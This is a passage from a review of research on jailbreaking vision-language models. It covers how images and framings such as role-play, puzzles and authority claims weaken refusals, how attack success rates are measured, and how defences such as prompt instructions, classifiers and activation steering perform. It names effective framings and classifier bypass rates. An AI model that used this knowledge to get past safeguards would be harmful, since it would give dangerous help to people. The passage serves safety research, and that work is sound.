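Δh = h(image, text) − h(text alone)

They then defined d as a direction of length 1 from the average refused request to the average answered one, and measured how far the image moved the activation along it:

s = Δh · d

The jailbreak-related representation shift, s, excludes other changes that an image makes to the activation, such as added information about colours and objects.

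The ratio of s to the total size of the change tended to exceed 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and stay below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Both s and the success rate grew when the researchers removed noise from a harmful picture. In a more controlled test, they paired each request with five pictures and ranked the pictures by how closely they matched the request. Closer matches produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. This could explain why related pictures helped the attack by Reza and colleagues more than unrelated ones did.

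Part of this pattern follows from the definition of d, which points towards answered requests, so they should score higher along it. Refused and answered requests may also differ in subject or severity. Two results partly address these concerns. Directions from three different collections of requests were similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7. When the researchers pushed the activations of refused requests along d, 67.7% to 80.1% of them became jailbreaks, so the direction affects behaviour.

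Wei, Li and colleagues also take the warnings in many harmful answers as a sign that the model had recognised the harm. This is weaker evidence, because Chua and colleagues found that recognition can return during the answer. A warning therefore does not show whether the model had recognised the harm before it began answering.

The study explains how an image can weaken refusals, but this doesn't mean that every image will. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image made some models stricter and others more permissive, so the shift must depend on the model as well as the picture. It is also untested whether a pictured character moves a model along the same direction as a harmful photograph does.

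### A fixed budget for safety

*GAMBIT* offers a different explanation for puzzles and games, in which the task uses up resources that the model needs for safety. It expresses the idea as

P(safe) = σ(total capacity − task load − threshold)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the total capacity is 10 and the threshold 3. A task load of 4 gives a 95% chance of staying safe, while a load of 9 gives 12%.

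The researchers call the model "conceptual" and do not measure capacity, load or the threshold. Fitting the formula to a single vision-language model's behaviour could not separate the capacity from the threshold, because only the difference between them affects the result. For example, a capacity of 12 with a threshold of 5 gives the same predictions as any other pair that differs by 7. Unless someone measures the load independently, the formula can describe almost any outcome.

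Some of the paper's own results also fit this explanation poorly. The researchers cut pictures into 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 pieces and tested both versions on four models and five categories of request. The 2 × 2 puzzle had a higher success rate than an intact picture in all 20 combinations of model and category. The harder 4 × 4 puzzle did better than the 2 × 2 puzzle in only 8 combinations and worse in 10. Hiding a keyword, which added another task, also reduced success on GPT-4o.

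The budget model could still be right if the harder puzzles prevented the vision-language model from understanding the request. Success rates can't settle this, because refusals and confused answers both count as failures. But cutting up the picture also hides its subject, which is a simpler explanation for why even an easy puzzle has a large effect.

The budget also lacks a clear physical meaning. *GAMBIT* links it to the context window and computation, but a model that reasons for longer uses more computation, so its total budget is not constant.

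A proper test of the budget model would keep the harmful request short and readable and add harmless puzzles of increasing difficulty. Researchers would first measure each puzzle's load independently of refusals, for instance by how much it reduced accuracy on an unrelated question. They would then record refusals, comprehension and the internal harm signal. To control for length, they would also test a version of each puzzle with the same number of tokens but nothing to solve. If the budget model is right, refusals should fall steadily as load rises, even when the vision-language model still understands the request.

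### Comparisons with human judgement and with hallucination

*Activation Manipulation Attack* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) draws on the framing effect from psychology, in which people judge the same information differently depending on how it is presented. For example, people make different choices about a medical programme when its results are described as lives saved rather than lives lost. The paper uses this effect to create scenarios that change how a vision-language model assesses the risk of a request.

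The comparison with the two medical descriptions fits the behaviour well but does not explain what causes it. Those descriptions are equivalent, whereas many jailbreak framings also change the information the model receives. A user's statement that a request is for a training course, if true, makes a harmless purpose more likely, so responding differently can be reasonable. The success of the full attack does not isolate the effect of framing either, because the attack also alters the image to disguise unusual activations. A closer test would give the model the same facts in different words and check whether its estimate of the risk changed along with its refusals.

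Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks and hallucinations (false information produced by a model) share a cause. In their examples, a prompt designed to prevent jailbreaks also helped two vision-language models judge the lengths of lines in an optical illusion, and a method for reducing hallucinations also made the models refuse jailbreak prompts that had previously worked.

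Jin and colleagues model a jailbreak as a search for an input that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely, and a hallucination as a search for an input that concentrates attention on a chosen token. Each search tries to reduce a number called a loss. They argue that the two losses converge when the output and the attention are both fully concentrated on their targets, and that both searches then change the input in similar ways.

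The mathematics supports only a limited connection. Both losses approach zero once both searches reach their targets, as they would in many unrelated problems. The convergence result requires a weighting term λ to approach zero, while the result about similar changes requires λ to be large, so the two results apply under different conditions. Concentrated attention also does not imply a false answer, since a model can attend closely to the right part of a picture.

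The experiments used 50 common-sense questions and optimised strings of text, without images, so they provide little evidence about role-play or pictures. The defences may have reduced both jailbreaks and hallucinations simply by making the models more cautious. If framings and hallucinations share a mechanism, a role-play that weakens refusals should also make a model less accurate about harmless pictures, even when its instructions about how carefully to answer stay the same.

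## How success is measured and how current models fare

Published attack success rates on GPT-5 range from about 2% to 98%. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate, averaged over 272 harmful requests, each in 60 versions with different framings and pictures. The highest comes from HACA, the attack that combines text and image strategies. The table lists these two results with others from earlier sections.

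| Test | Attack | Attempts per request | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over 60 framed versions | 1 for each version | 2.17% |
| Tan and colleagues | Article comic | 1 | 9.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Any comic | Up to 5 | 31.5% |
| *StructBreak* | Diagrams that had already worked on a test model | Up to 3 | 95% |
| HACA | Text and image strategies chosen by a planning model | Up to 10 | 97.71% |

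Some of these attacks are stronger than others, but the studies also used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so the last column alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the attacks.

### Repeated attempts

A study that counts any success in five tries, as *GAMBIT* does, or in ten, as HACA does, can report a high success rate for an attack that fails on most individual attempts. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 67% in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% in ten.

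Repetition helps less when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never succeed, so the average for one attempt is 20%. At least one of five attempts will succeed on about 92% of the easier requests and none of the others, or about 46% overall. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. Researchers therefore can't convert a five-attempt rate into a single-attempt rate without the results for each request.

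Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is realistic, since a chatbot's users can try again, but readers need to know the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots results against the number of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

### Requests, model versions and filters

The subject of a request has a large effect on how often models give harmful answers. In MMJailBench, Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in 42% of cases involving deception but only 12% of those involving violence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 15% for cybercrime to under 1% for sexual content. A test with more requests about fraud and hacking would make both models look weaker.

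*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested one version of a text-only attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with requests from two standard collections. The attack succeeded on 62% or 66% of 50 requests from the first collection, depending on the judge, but on only 2% of 80 requests from the second. A different judge scored the second collection, so the difference in requests may not explain the whole gap.

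The 2025 picture attack by Yang, Fan and colleagues also did worse on GPT-4o when another laboratory tested it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 23.00%, compared with the original 42.24%, but it used different requests and a stricter definition of success. Companies also update models without renaming them. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch.

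Filters also affect the results. To measure GPT-6 Astra's own refusals, OpenAI switched off its production safeguards, including its classifiers, for the jailbreak tests.

In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology prompts, and checked the exchanges with the company's deployed classifier. The classifier blocked nearly all exchanges from most of the jailbreaks. However, a prompt that combined a false official purpose with injected instructions got through 84% of the time on two of the models, and a set of optimised strings got through 92% to 100% of the time. These figures count every exchange the classifier allowed, so they may include answers useless to an attacker.

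Companies and attackers sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. After a well-known jailbreaker published outputs from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the outputs did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for grading how severe a jailbreak is.

### What a judge counts as harmful

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must keep a soup recipe secret, and a user's role-play prompt gets it to talk about choosing fine ingredients and cooking them patiently. The reply contains no refusal and sounds like instructions, but nobody could make the soup from it. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would count the jailbreak as a success, and a model acting as judge might too. If the chatbot had invented exact quantities, the judge would need the real recipe to spot the mistake.

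Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Simple rules can also miss successes. Another attack in the same paper scored zero on every model with a phrase-matching judge and up to 43% on GPT models with a different judge. He and Li's attack succeeded on 34% of 50 requests to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when GPT-4 was the judge and on 52% when Llama Guard was.

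*ATTCK-R* (2026) checked three judge models against labels from two doctoral students in cybersecurity, using a sample drawn from 300 conversations. The judges' F1 scores were 86%, 66% and 62%. This score falls when a judge flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones, and 100% is perfect. The best judge wrongly flagged an estimated 12% of harmless answers and missed 15% of harmful ones. If r is the true success rate, such a judge will report on average

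measured rate = 0.85r + 0.12(1 − r)

A true success rate of 5% would appear as about 16%, and one of 90% as about 78%. The judge's errors therefore make resistant and vulnerable models look more alike than they are. *ATTCK-R* estimates the expected error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points, but by this formula the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

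Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm. This judge would wrongly flag at least one of ten harmless answers 72% of the time if its errors were independent.

One remedy is a panel of judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside test of Anthropic models, counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. If all five had the error rates above and erred independently, the panel would wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless answers and miss about 16% of harmful ones. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because judge models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

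*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with human labels and found that accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and target model. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's error rates once and apply the same correction everywhere. A judge that works well on plain answers may do badly on answers written in character or mixed with another task.

Graded scoring addresses how to define a successful jailbreak. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores how specific and convincing an answer is. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of that work, many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to harmless prompts.

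Jia and colleagues score each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and from 1 to 5 for both detail and fit to the request. An attack succeeds only if the answer gets at least 3 on each, so the vague speech about soup would fail on detail.

The separate scores can also reveal differences between models with the same success rate. FigStep, the attack that prints the request in an image, succeeded 4.20% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's answers averaged 3.70 for detail and 1.76 for harmfulness, while Claude's averaged 1.50 and 2.01. GPT-5 apparently gave long, harmless answers where Claude gave short ones, as one would expect from OpenAI's safe-completion training. These scores still depend on the judge that assigns them.

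### Confidence intervals

HACA's text strategies succeeded on 47 of 50 requests to GPT-5, or 94%. With another 50 requests of the same kind, the result would probably have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed share p of n requests, the Wilson method calculates it as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

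where z is 1.96. For 47 successes in 50, the interval runs from about 84% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit of almost 101%, which is impossible.

When HACA added image strategies, it succeeded on all 50 requests, for an interval of about 93% to 100%. The two intervals overlap, but both versions used the same requests, so comparing them request by request is better. Three outcomes changed, all from failure to success. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time, so the experiment is too small to show that the images helped.

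Large tests can be less precise than they look. MMJailBench has 16,320 cases per model, but they come from only 272 requests, and versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together. Confidence intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for bias from a lenient judge or an unusual choice of requests.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A model that stops refusing may still give worse answers than usual, because it is also playing a part or decoding a message. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it with five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, which the models would answer with or without a jailbreak:

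relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, the set that required the most reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average with 28 jailbreaks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
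| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Across all five sets, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Most of the loss for Opus came from a set about gene cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Judging by the scores, this set seems to have only 33 questions. On the other four sets, the loss averaged about 3.5%.

These averages mostly reflect ciphers, which make up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks. Weaker models lose accuracy on ciphers largely because they can't decode the question. Seven jailbreaks use a persona, but five combine it with a cipher and two with injected instructions, so the study gives no separate figure for role-play.

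The best evidence on role-play comes from a group of representative jailbreaks that don't use ciphers and rely on techniques such as role-play and injected instructions. The performance loss they caused fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% on the stronger models. The prompt with the false official purpose caused a somewhat larger loss, at 10% to 14%. None of the tests used images.

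Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, including among the nine without ciphers. Long composite templates may therefore reduce accuracy more than short ones, although nine is a small sample. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on longer biology tasks with tools, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by an average of 40%, so jailbreaks that cause small losses on single questions may cause larger ones on longer tasks.

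The study measured how well models answer under a jailbreak, not how often a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. Its results suggest that once a strong model has stopped refusing, any loss in answer quality caused by the jailbreak offers little protection.

### Results on recent models

MMJailBench, from August 2026, is the most detailed test of framings and pictures together. It pairs each of six framings with each of five kinds of relevant picture, with the instructions either typed or printed in an image. The table gives results for six of the 16 models tested. The last two columns show the gap between the most and least successful framings and the gap between the most and least successful kinds of picture.

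| Model | Average success | Gap between framings | Gap between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17% | 8.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96% | 32.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50% | 59.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.80% | 44.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.61% | 70.6 points | 2.8 points |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.38% | 62.6 points | 11.3 points |

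Framing mattered more than the kind of picture on all 16 models. Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation, but on 14 of the models the gap between the easiest and hardest requests was larger than the gap between the most and least effective framings. This comparison is somewhat biased against framing, because the extremes of 272 requests will usually be further apart than the extremes of six framings.

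Stories, structured documents and academic contexts generally worked best, while prompts that imitated a system role did poorly. Claims of authority worked better in a picture. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 34.77% of the time with no image, 36.96% with a blank one and 47.73% with a picture of an authorisation document. Even the least effective relevant picture reached 43.22%, so much of that gain is not specific to authority.

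Printing the instructions in an image lowered the average success rate from 50.70% to 40.59%. Misreading explains little of this drop, since the rate still fell from 50.89% to 42.34% when Wang and colleagues excluded requests the models misunderstood. This agrees with earlier evidence that moving words into a picture does not by itself weaken refusals.

GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own, which might have favoured it. But Jia and colleagues also found low attack success rates for GPT-5, between about 4% and 15% depending on the attack, compared with 0.5% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 resisted the 2025 picture attack better than Claude did, but Claude resisted several other attacks better, so their ranking depends on which attacks are tested.

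XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* covers slightly newer models and rates GPT-5.2 safe in 92.14% of its tests with images and text. In text-only attacks, the worst-case safety scores were 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Conversations that broke a harmful goal into steps worked much better than fixed templates, which often failed.

A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. The strongest version of He and Li's text-only attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of 50 requests to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. PAIR, an older automated attack that they ran on a reduced budget, averaged 13.5% to 17% on these models. Another older attack averaged 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

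Neither MMJailBench nor OmniSafeBench-MM includes GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so the benchmarks' rates may not apply to the newest systems. OpenAI tested Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and reports that it generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats jailbreaks as a separate category, so this result is probably weak evidence of how Astra handles role-play or distraction presented in images.

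For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. This puts the earlier models at a disadvantage and may exaggerate Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used for training data, to check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Astra also did better than earlier models against new attackers that adapted over several turns.

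Astra scored 99.99% on tests in which users try to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI cautioned in its GPT-5.2 report that prompt-injection tests like this overstate a model's robustness, because the company can test only the attacks it knows about.

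## Defences against framed requests

Developers can defend against framed requests by adding instructions to the prompt, screening it with a separate classifier, training the model differently, adjusting its activations, or checking the answer before the user sees it. Each of these defences can also block harmless requests. This risk is greater with framed requests because novelists, teachers and security staff use many of the same framings as attackers.

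### Defensive instructions

The easiest defence to deploy is a written instruction that software adds to every prompt. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one designed against attacks that put harmful content in an image. The instruction tells the model to check both the image and the text for harm. It also specifies how to refuse, because models kept complying when it did not. A final clause tells the model to carry out harmless requests as usual, which should limit over-refusal. The defence needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models.

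The fixed instruction did poorly on subjects such as law, finance and health, so the researchers added an adaptive version. They give a second language model a harmful request that got through, the instruction that failed to stop it and the resulting answer. This model rewrites the instruction until the target model refuses. The researchers store the rewritten instructions that also work on other examples. When a new request arrives, the software adds the stored instruction that suits it best, or it can add none if the request resembles none of the stored harmful examples (*MTMCS-Bench*, 2026).

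AdaShield worked well against the kind of attack it was built for. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested six open models with harmful content placed in pictures. AdaShield's fixed instruction cut the average attack success rate from 22.2% to 3.5%, and the adaptive version cut it to 2.0%.

The fixed instruction was much less effective against composite framings. *GAMBIT* tested it on GPT-4o against the paper's own combination of a role, a puzzle and a game.

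| Category | No defence | With AdaShield |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 95.33% | 92.00% |
| Financial | 92.00% | 88.67% |
| Violence | 92.00% | 82.67% |

Each category has 150 requests, so the instruction stopped five attacks in each of the first two categories and 14 in the third. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked, so the rates understate the instruction's effect on single attempts. If the attempts were independent, the drop for violence would mean that the success rate of a single attempt fell from about 40% to 30%. Even so, the attack kept most of its effectiveness.

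AdaShield's instruction tells the model to look for harmful content, but does not state that the safety rules still apply during role-play or a game. *GAMBIT* proposes a system prompt that puts safety above game rules and role-play, but does not test one. It also suggests that a model that refused all role-play might be immune, though such a model would be of little use for writing fiction.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report that AdaShield did not reduce performance on standard harmless tasks, but such tasks probably include few requests that resemble harmful ones. When Tan and colleagues tried AdaShield on harmless comics about sensitive topics, it caused severe over-refusal. A milder instruction has smaller side effects. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested a short reminder to answer responsibly on four text-only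 models. It raised their safety scores by 6 to 11 points out of 100 with almost no loss of ability.

*Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extended defensive instructions to video. Its system prompt instructs the model to treat video as a separate kind of input that needs close scrutiny. The table compares this prompt with an older one written for images.

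| System prompt | Request printed in a picture | The same picture repeated as a video | The researchers' own video attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 25.0% | 38.8% |
| Written for images | 8.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Written for video | 0.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The new prompt almost eliminated successes for the two simpler attacks but reduced them by only about a third for the more complex one. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more videos of every kind, including harmless ones.

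### Classifiers that read the input

An input classifier is a separate model that labels a request before the main model answers it. In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem describe one for vision-language models that identifies the type of harm, adds safety guidance written for that type, and then blocks, reframes or forwards the request. Reframing gives the user a safe version of the answer, whereas a simple filter would give no answer. The method consistently reduced jailbreaks on five models while preserving their usefulness.

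Input classifiers should work best on well-known role-play templates and open claims of a special mode, which have distinctive wording. Requests that cite a professional context are harder to classify because a real nurse or locksmith might write the same sentence as an attacker.

*Guarding the Guardrails* tested whether a list of known techniques helps a model detect jailbreaks. The researchers took 91 conversations in which students had jailbroken Minerva-7B, showed GPT-5 only the students' messages, and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign". GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the list and 78.0% with it. With the list, it caught 13 attacks that it had missed without it, but missed two that it had caught. It missed another 18 both times. If the list had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time.

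The list may have made GPT-5 better at recognising jailbreaks, or just more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. All 91 conversations were successful attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. GPT-5 also remained poor at naming the techniques used. In a second test, the share of broad technique families it identified in a conversation rose from 22% without the list to 26% with it.

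The researchers regard missed attacks as more serious than false alarms, but when most users are harmless, false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 78% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. A service that refused every flagged conversation would block 78 jailbreaks and 4,995 harmless conversations, so more than 98% of its refusals would be mistaken.

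### Why detectors lose accuracy over a conversation

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector called GradSafe, which uses the model's own parameters. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which here shows how the parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector measures how closely a new gradient g matches a stored average u from known harmful requests:

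score = (g · u) ÷ (‖g‖ ‖u‖)

To apply this to conversations, the researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written jailbreak conversations. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing gives 0.5.

With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from a language model, but 0.76 when they came from real users. An alarm threshold that flagged 8.74% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.85% of the real ones. Real users write about distressing subjects, play roles and give elaborate instructions, all of which can resemble an attack. The artificial conversations were also shorter, which made them easier to tell apart from attacks. A few of the real conversations contained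 jailbreak templates, so not every alarm was false.

The next table shows accuracy against real conversations by the number of messages scored together, the attack and the model. The column for Crescendo, the gradual escalation attack, covers 149 successful conversations.

| User messages scored together | People's jailbreaks, Llama | Crescendo, Llama | People's jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
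| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector performed worse when given more of the conversation. The researchers attribute this to dilution, meaning that harmless messages add to the gradient and pull it away from the harmful direction. That explanation does not fit Qwen, where the detector did best with the whole conversation, though it was only slightly better than guessing.

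The detector often scored Crescendo conversations lower than harmless ones. The attacker's messages are mostly polite, general questions, and the harmful material first appears in the model's replies, which the detector does not read. A detector that acts before the model answers can prevent a harmful reply altogether, but one that reads only the user's messages lacks the most useful evidence of gradual escalation.

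### Safety training on framed examples

Safety training can cover any framing that developers think to include. Shayegani and colleagues almost eliminated the weakness to altered speaker markers this way, and the same training can include stories, distracting tasks and requests printed in images. The training data also needs harmless requests in the same framings and images, because a model trained on stories that contain only harmful requests may learn to refuse stories, much as Xue and colleagues' model learned to refuse ordinary questions.

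Two other training methods do not depend on predicting how a request will be framed. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite them. Circuit breakers train the model so that harmful content produces activations very different from those it produced before this training, which disrupts the answer.

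Assogba and colleagues compared both methods with the written reminder and with their own sparse-autoencoder method, explained below. They used 12 fixed attacks, including role-play, developer modes and persuasion. The safety score falls as answers become more useful to an attacker. The figures in brackets are scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

| Model | No defence | Written reminder | Sparse autoencoder | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
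|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 (65.7) | 60.1 (67.7) | 63.3 (56.4) | 91.3 (44.6) | 83.2 (46.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 (81.1) | 63.8 (80.6) | 70.5 (71.9) | 99.3 (25.7) | 87.4 (35.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 (84.5) | 77.3 (84.8) | 74.1 (77.7) | 99.8 (17.4) | 74.3 (85.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 (80.2) | 64.1 (82.0) | 70.4 (72.8) | 79.5 (76.5) | 86.2 (77.0) |

Latent adversarial training made Gemma 2 9B and Llama almost immune to these attacks but ruined their ability to follow instructions. On Qwen, both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers improved safety substantially with little loss of that ability. The researchers' overall assessment of circuit breakers is harsher than one would expect from these results, because their combined measure of usefulness includes the fluency of answers to harmful requests. Circuit breakers are supposed to spoil those answers, so IFEval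 is a fairer measure of what ordinary users lose.

### Reasoning about the underlying request

A model that reasons before answering can work out what its answer would give the user. For the cook's story, it would identify the usable soup recipe in the finished text, then decide whether it would give that recipe to someone who asked for it plainly. This should help most against role-play and against distraction framings, where the request is easy to overlook among other tasks.

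The reasoning has to include this step, since reasoning in general gave Qwen3-14B little protection from role-play. Song and colleagues stopped most of their own attacks on Qwen3-VL by instructing the model to transcribe and assess hard-to-read text first. *GAMBIT* proposes a compulsory safety check in the model's reasoning before it starts any task, but does not test it against its own attack.

Such a check makes every answer slower and more expensive. It may also cause over-refusal if the model discards the framing completely, since a professional context can be a good reason to answer. The check should remove only details that don't affect how someone could use the answer, such as a fictional narrator, and keep those that can affect it, as a stated purpose sometimes does.

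### Changing the model's activations

Developers with access to a model's internals can also correct its activations as it processes a prompt. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Assogba and colleagues tried to find a more selective correction with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and back. Training keeps most features at zero for any given token. This is meant to make each feature represent something more specific than a single number in the original activation does, since each of those numbers usually contributes to many unrelated concepts.

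The researchers took 404 harmful requests and put each one into five jailbreak templates, including an amoral character and a developer mode. They then compared the features for the words of the request when it stood alone and when the same words appeared inside a template:

d = average features of the request alone − average features of the same words in the template

Because the words are identical, d measures how the framing changes the model's representation of the request. The researchers used a statistical test to find features that shifted consistently across the 2,020 pairs and ranked them by the size and consistency of the shift. During use, software adds the average shift back to the highest-ranked features, so the rest of the model receives a representation closer to that of a plain request.

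Once the features and strength are fixed, the correction adds the same vector to the activation at each token, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The software therefore doesn't need to run the autoencoder each time. Researchers use the autoencoder to choose a better vector. On Llama, all of the 25 highest-ranked features became weaker inside the templates, and 19 of them disappeared. These templates seem to work mostly by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate. Chua and colleagues found a similarly suppressed refusal signal for a "Do Anything Now" persona. The features are hard to interpret. The top one responds to text about legal limits on free speech, but another responds to text about musicians.

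For the table above, the researchers chose settings that lowered no measure of ability by more than 10 points. Safety rose by about 7 to 17 points. On all four models, this was better than a similar correction calculated without the autoencoder, though only slightly on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, the written reminder improved safety even more, without reducing ability. Stronger settings raised safety to about 99 on every model but lowered IFEval scores to between 24 and 30.

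The method also worked on attacks that reword the request, although it had learned only from templates that leave its wording unchanged. On an over-refusal test of about 16,000 prompts, the models' tendency to answer fell more slowly than their ability to follow instructions. All four models were text-only, so these results do not show whether the correction would work when the framing is in a picture.

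### Classifiers that read the output

An output classifier checks the model's answer. A framing changes how the model interprets a request, but the attacker still needs a usable answer. A soup recipe, for example, has the same ingredients and quantities whether the model presents it as a retired cook's speech or as part of a corrected school test. The answer is text even when the request is in an image, so the classifier can recognise harmful instructions without reading the image.

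Assogba and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service as an input filter and as an output filter. They used the 12 fixed attacks and PAIR, an automated attack that revises each prompt based on the target's answer. The table shows how much of the gap between the undefended models' average safety score and a perfect score each filter closed.

| Filter | Fixed attacks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 57% | 24% |
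| Output | 45% | 27% |

The input filter did better than the output filter on the fixed attacks, which include several well-known templates, but lost more of its effect against PAIR. This fits the idea that output filters depend less on the framing. But the two filters differed little against PAIR, and neither narrowed the gap much.

An answer can also look harmless without the question. A list of quantities, for instance, may mean little until the reader knows what it is for. Anthropic's classifiers have changed partly for this reason. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), began as a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

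Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a classifier that reads the user's message and the answer together. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests by human attackers, but needed 50% more computation than the system it replaced. Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only the exchanges that the first one flags. The first stage can be very sensitive because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal.

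The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations and so adds almost no computation. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The final decision combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, reports that the whole system uses one fortieth as much compute as the classifier that reads every exchange in full. Running that classifier on 5.5% of exchanges would reduce its compute only about eighteenfold, so the second stage probably uses a smaller model as well.

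The new system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of false alarms should be lower. These figures are for classifiers that target specific harms rather than all harmful content. Anthropic's example is help with biological or chemical weapons, which few users discuss. A classifier for fraud or harassment, which come up constantly in fiction and ordinary work, would probably refuse many more harmless requests at the same level of protection.

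### Attackers who adapt

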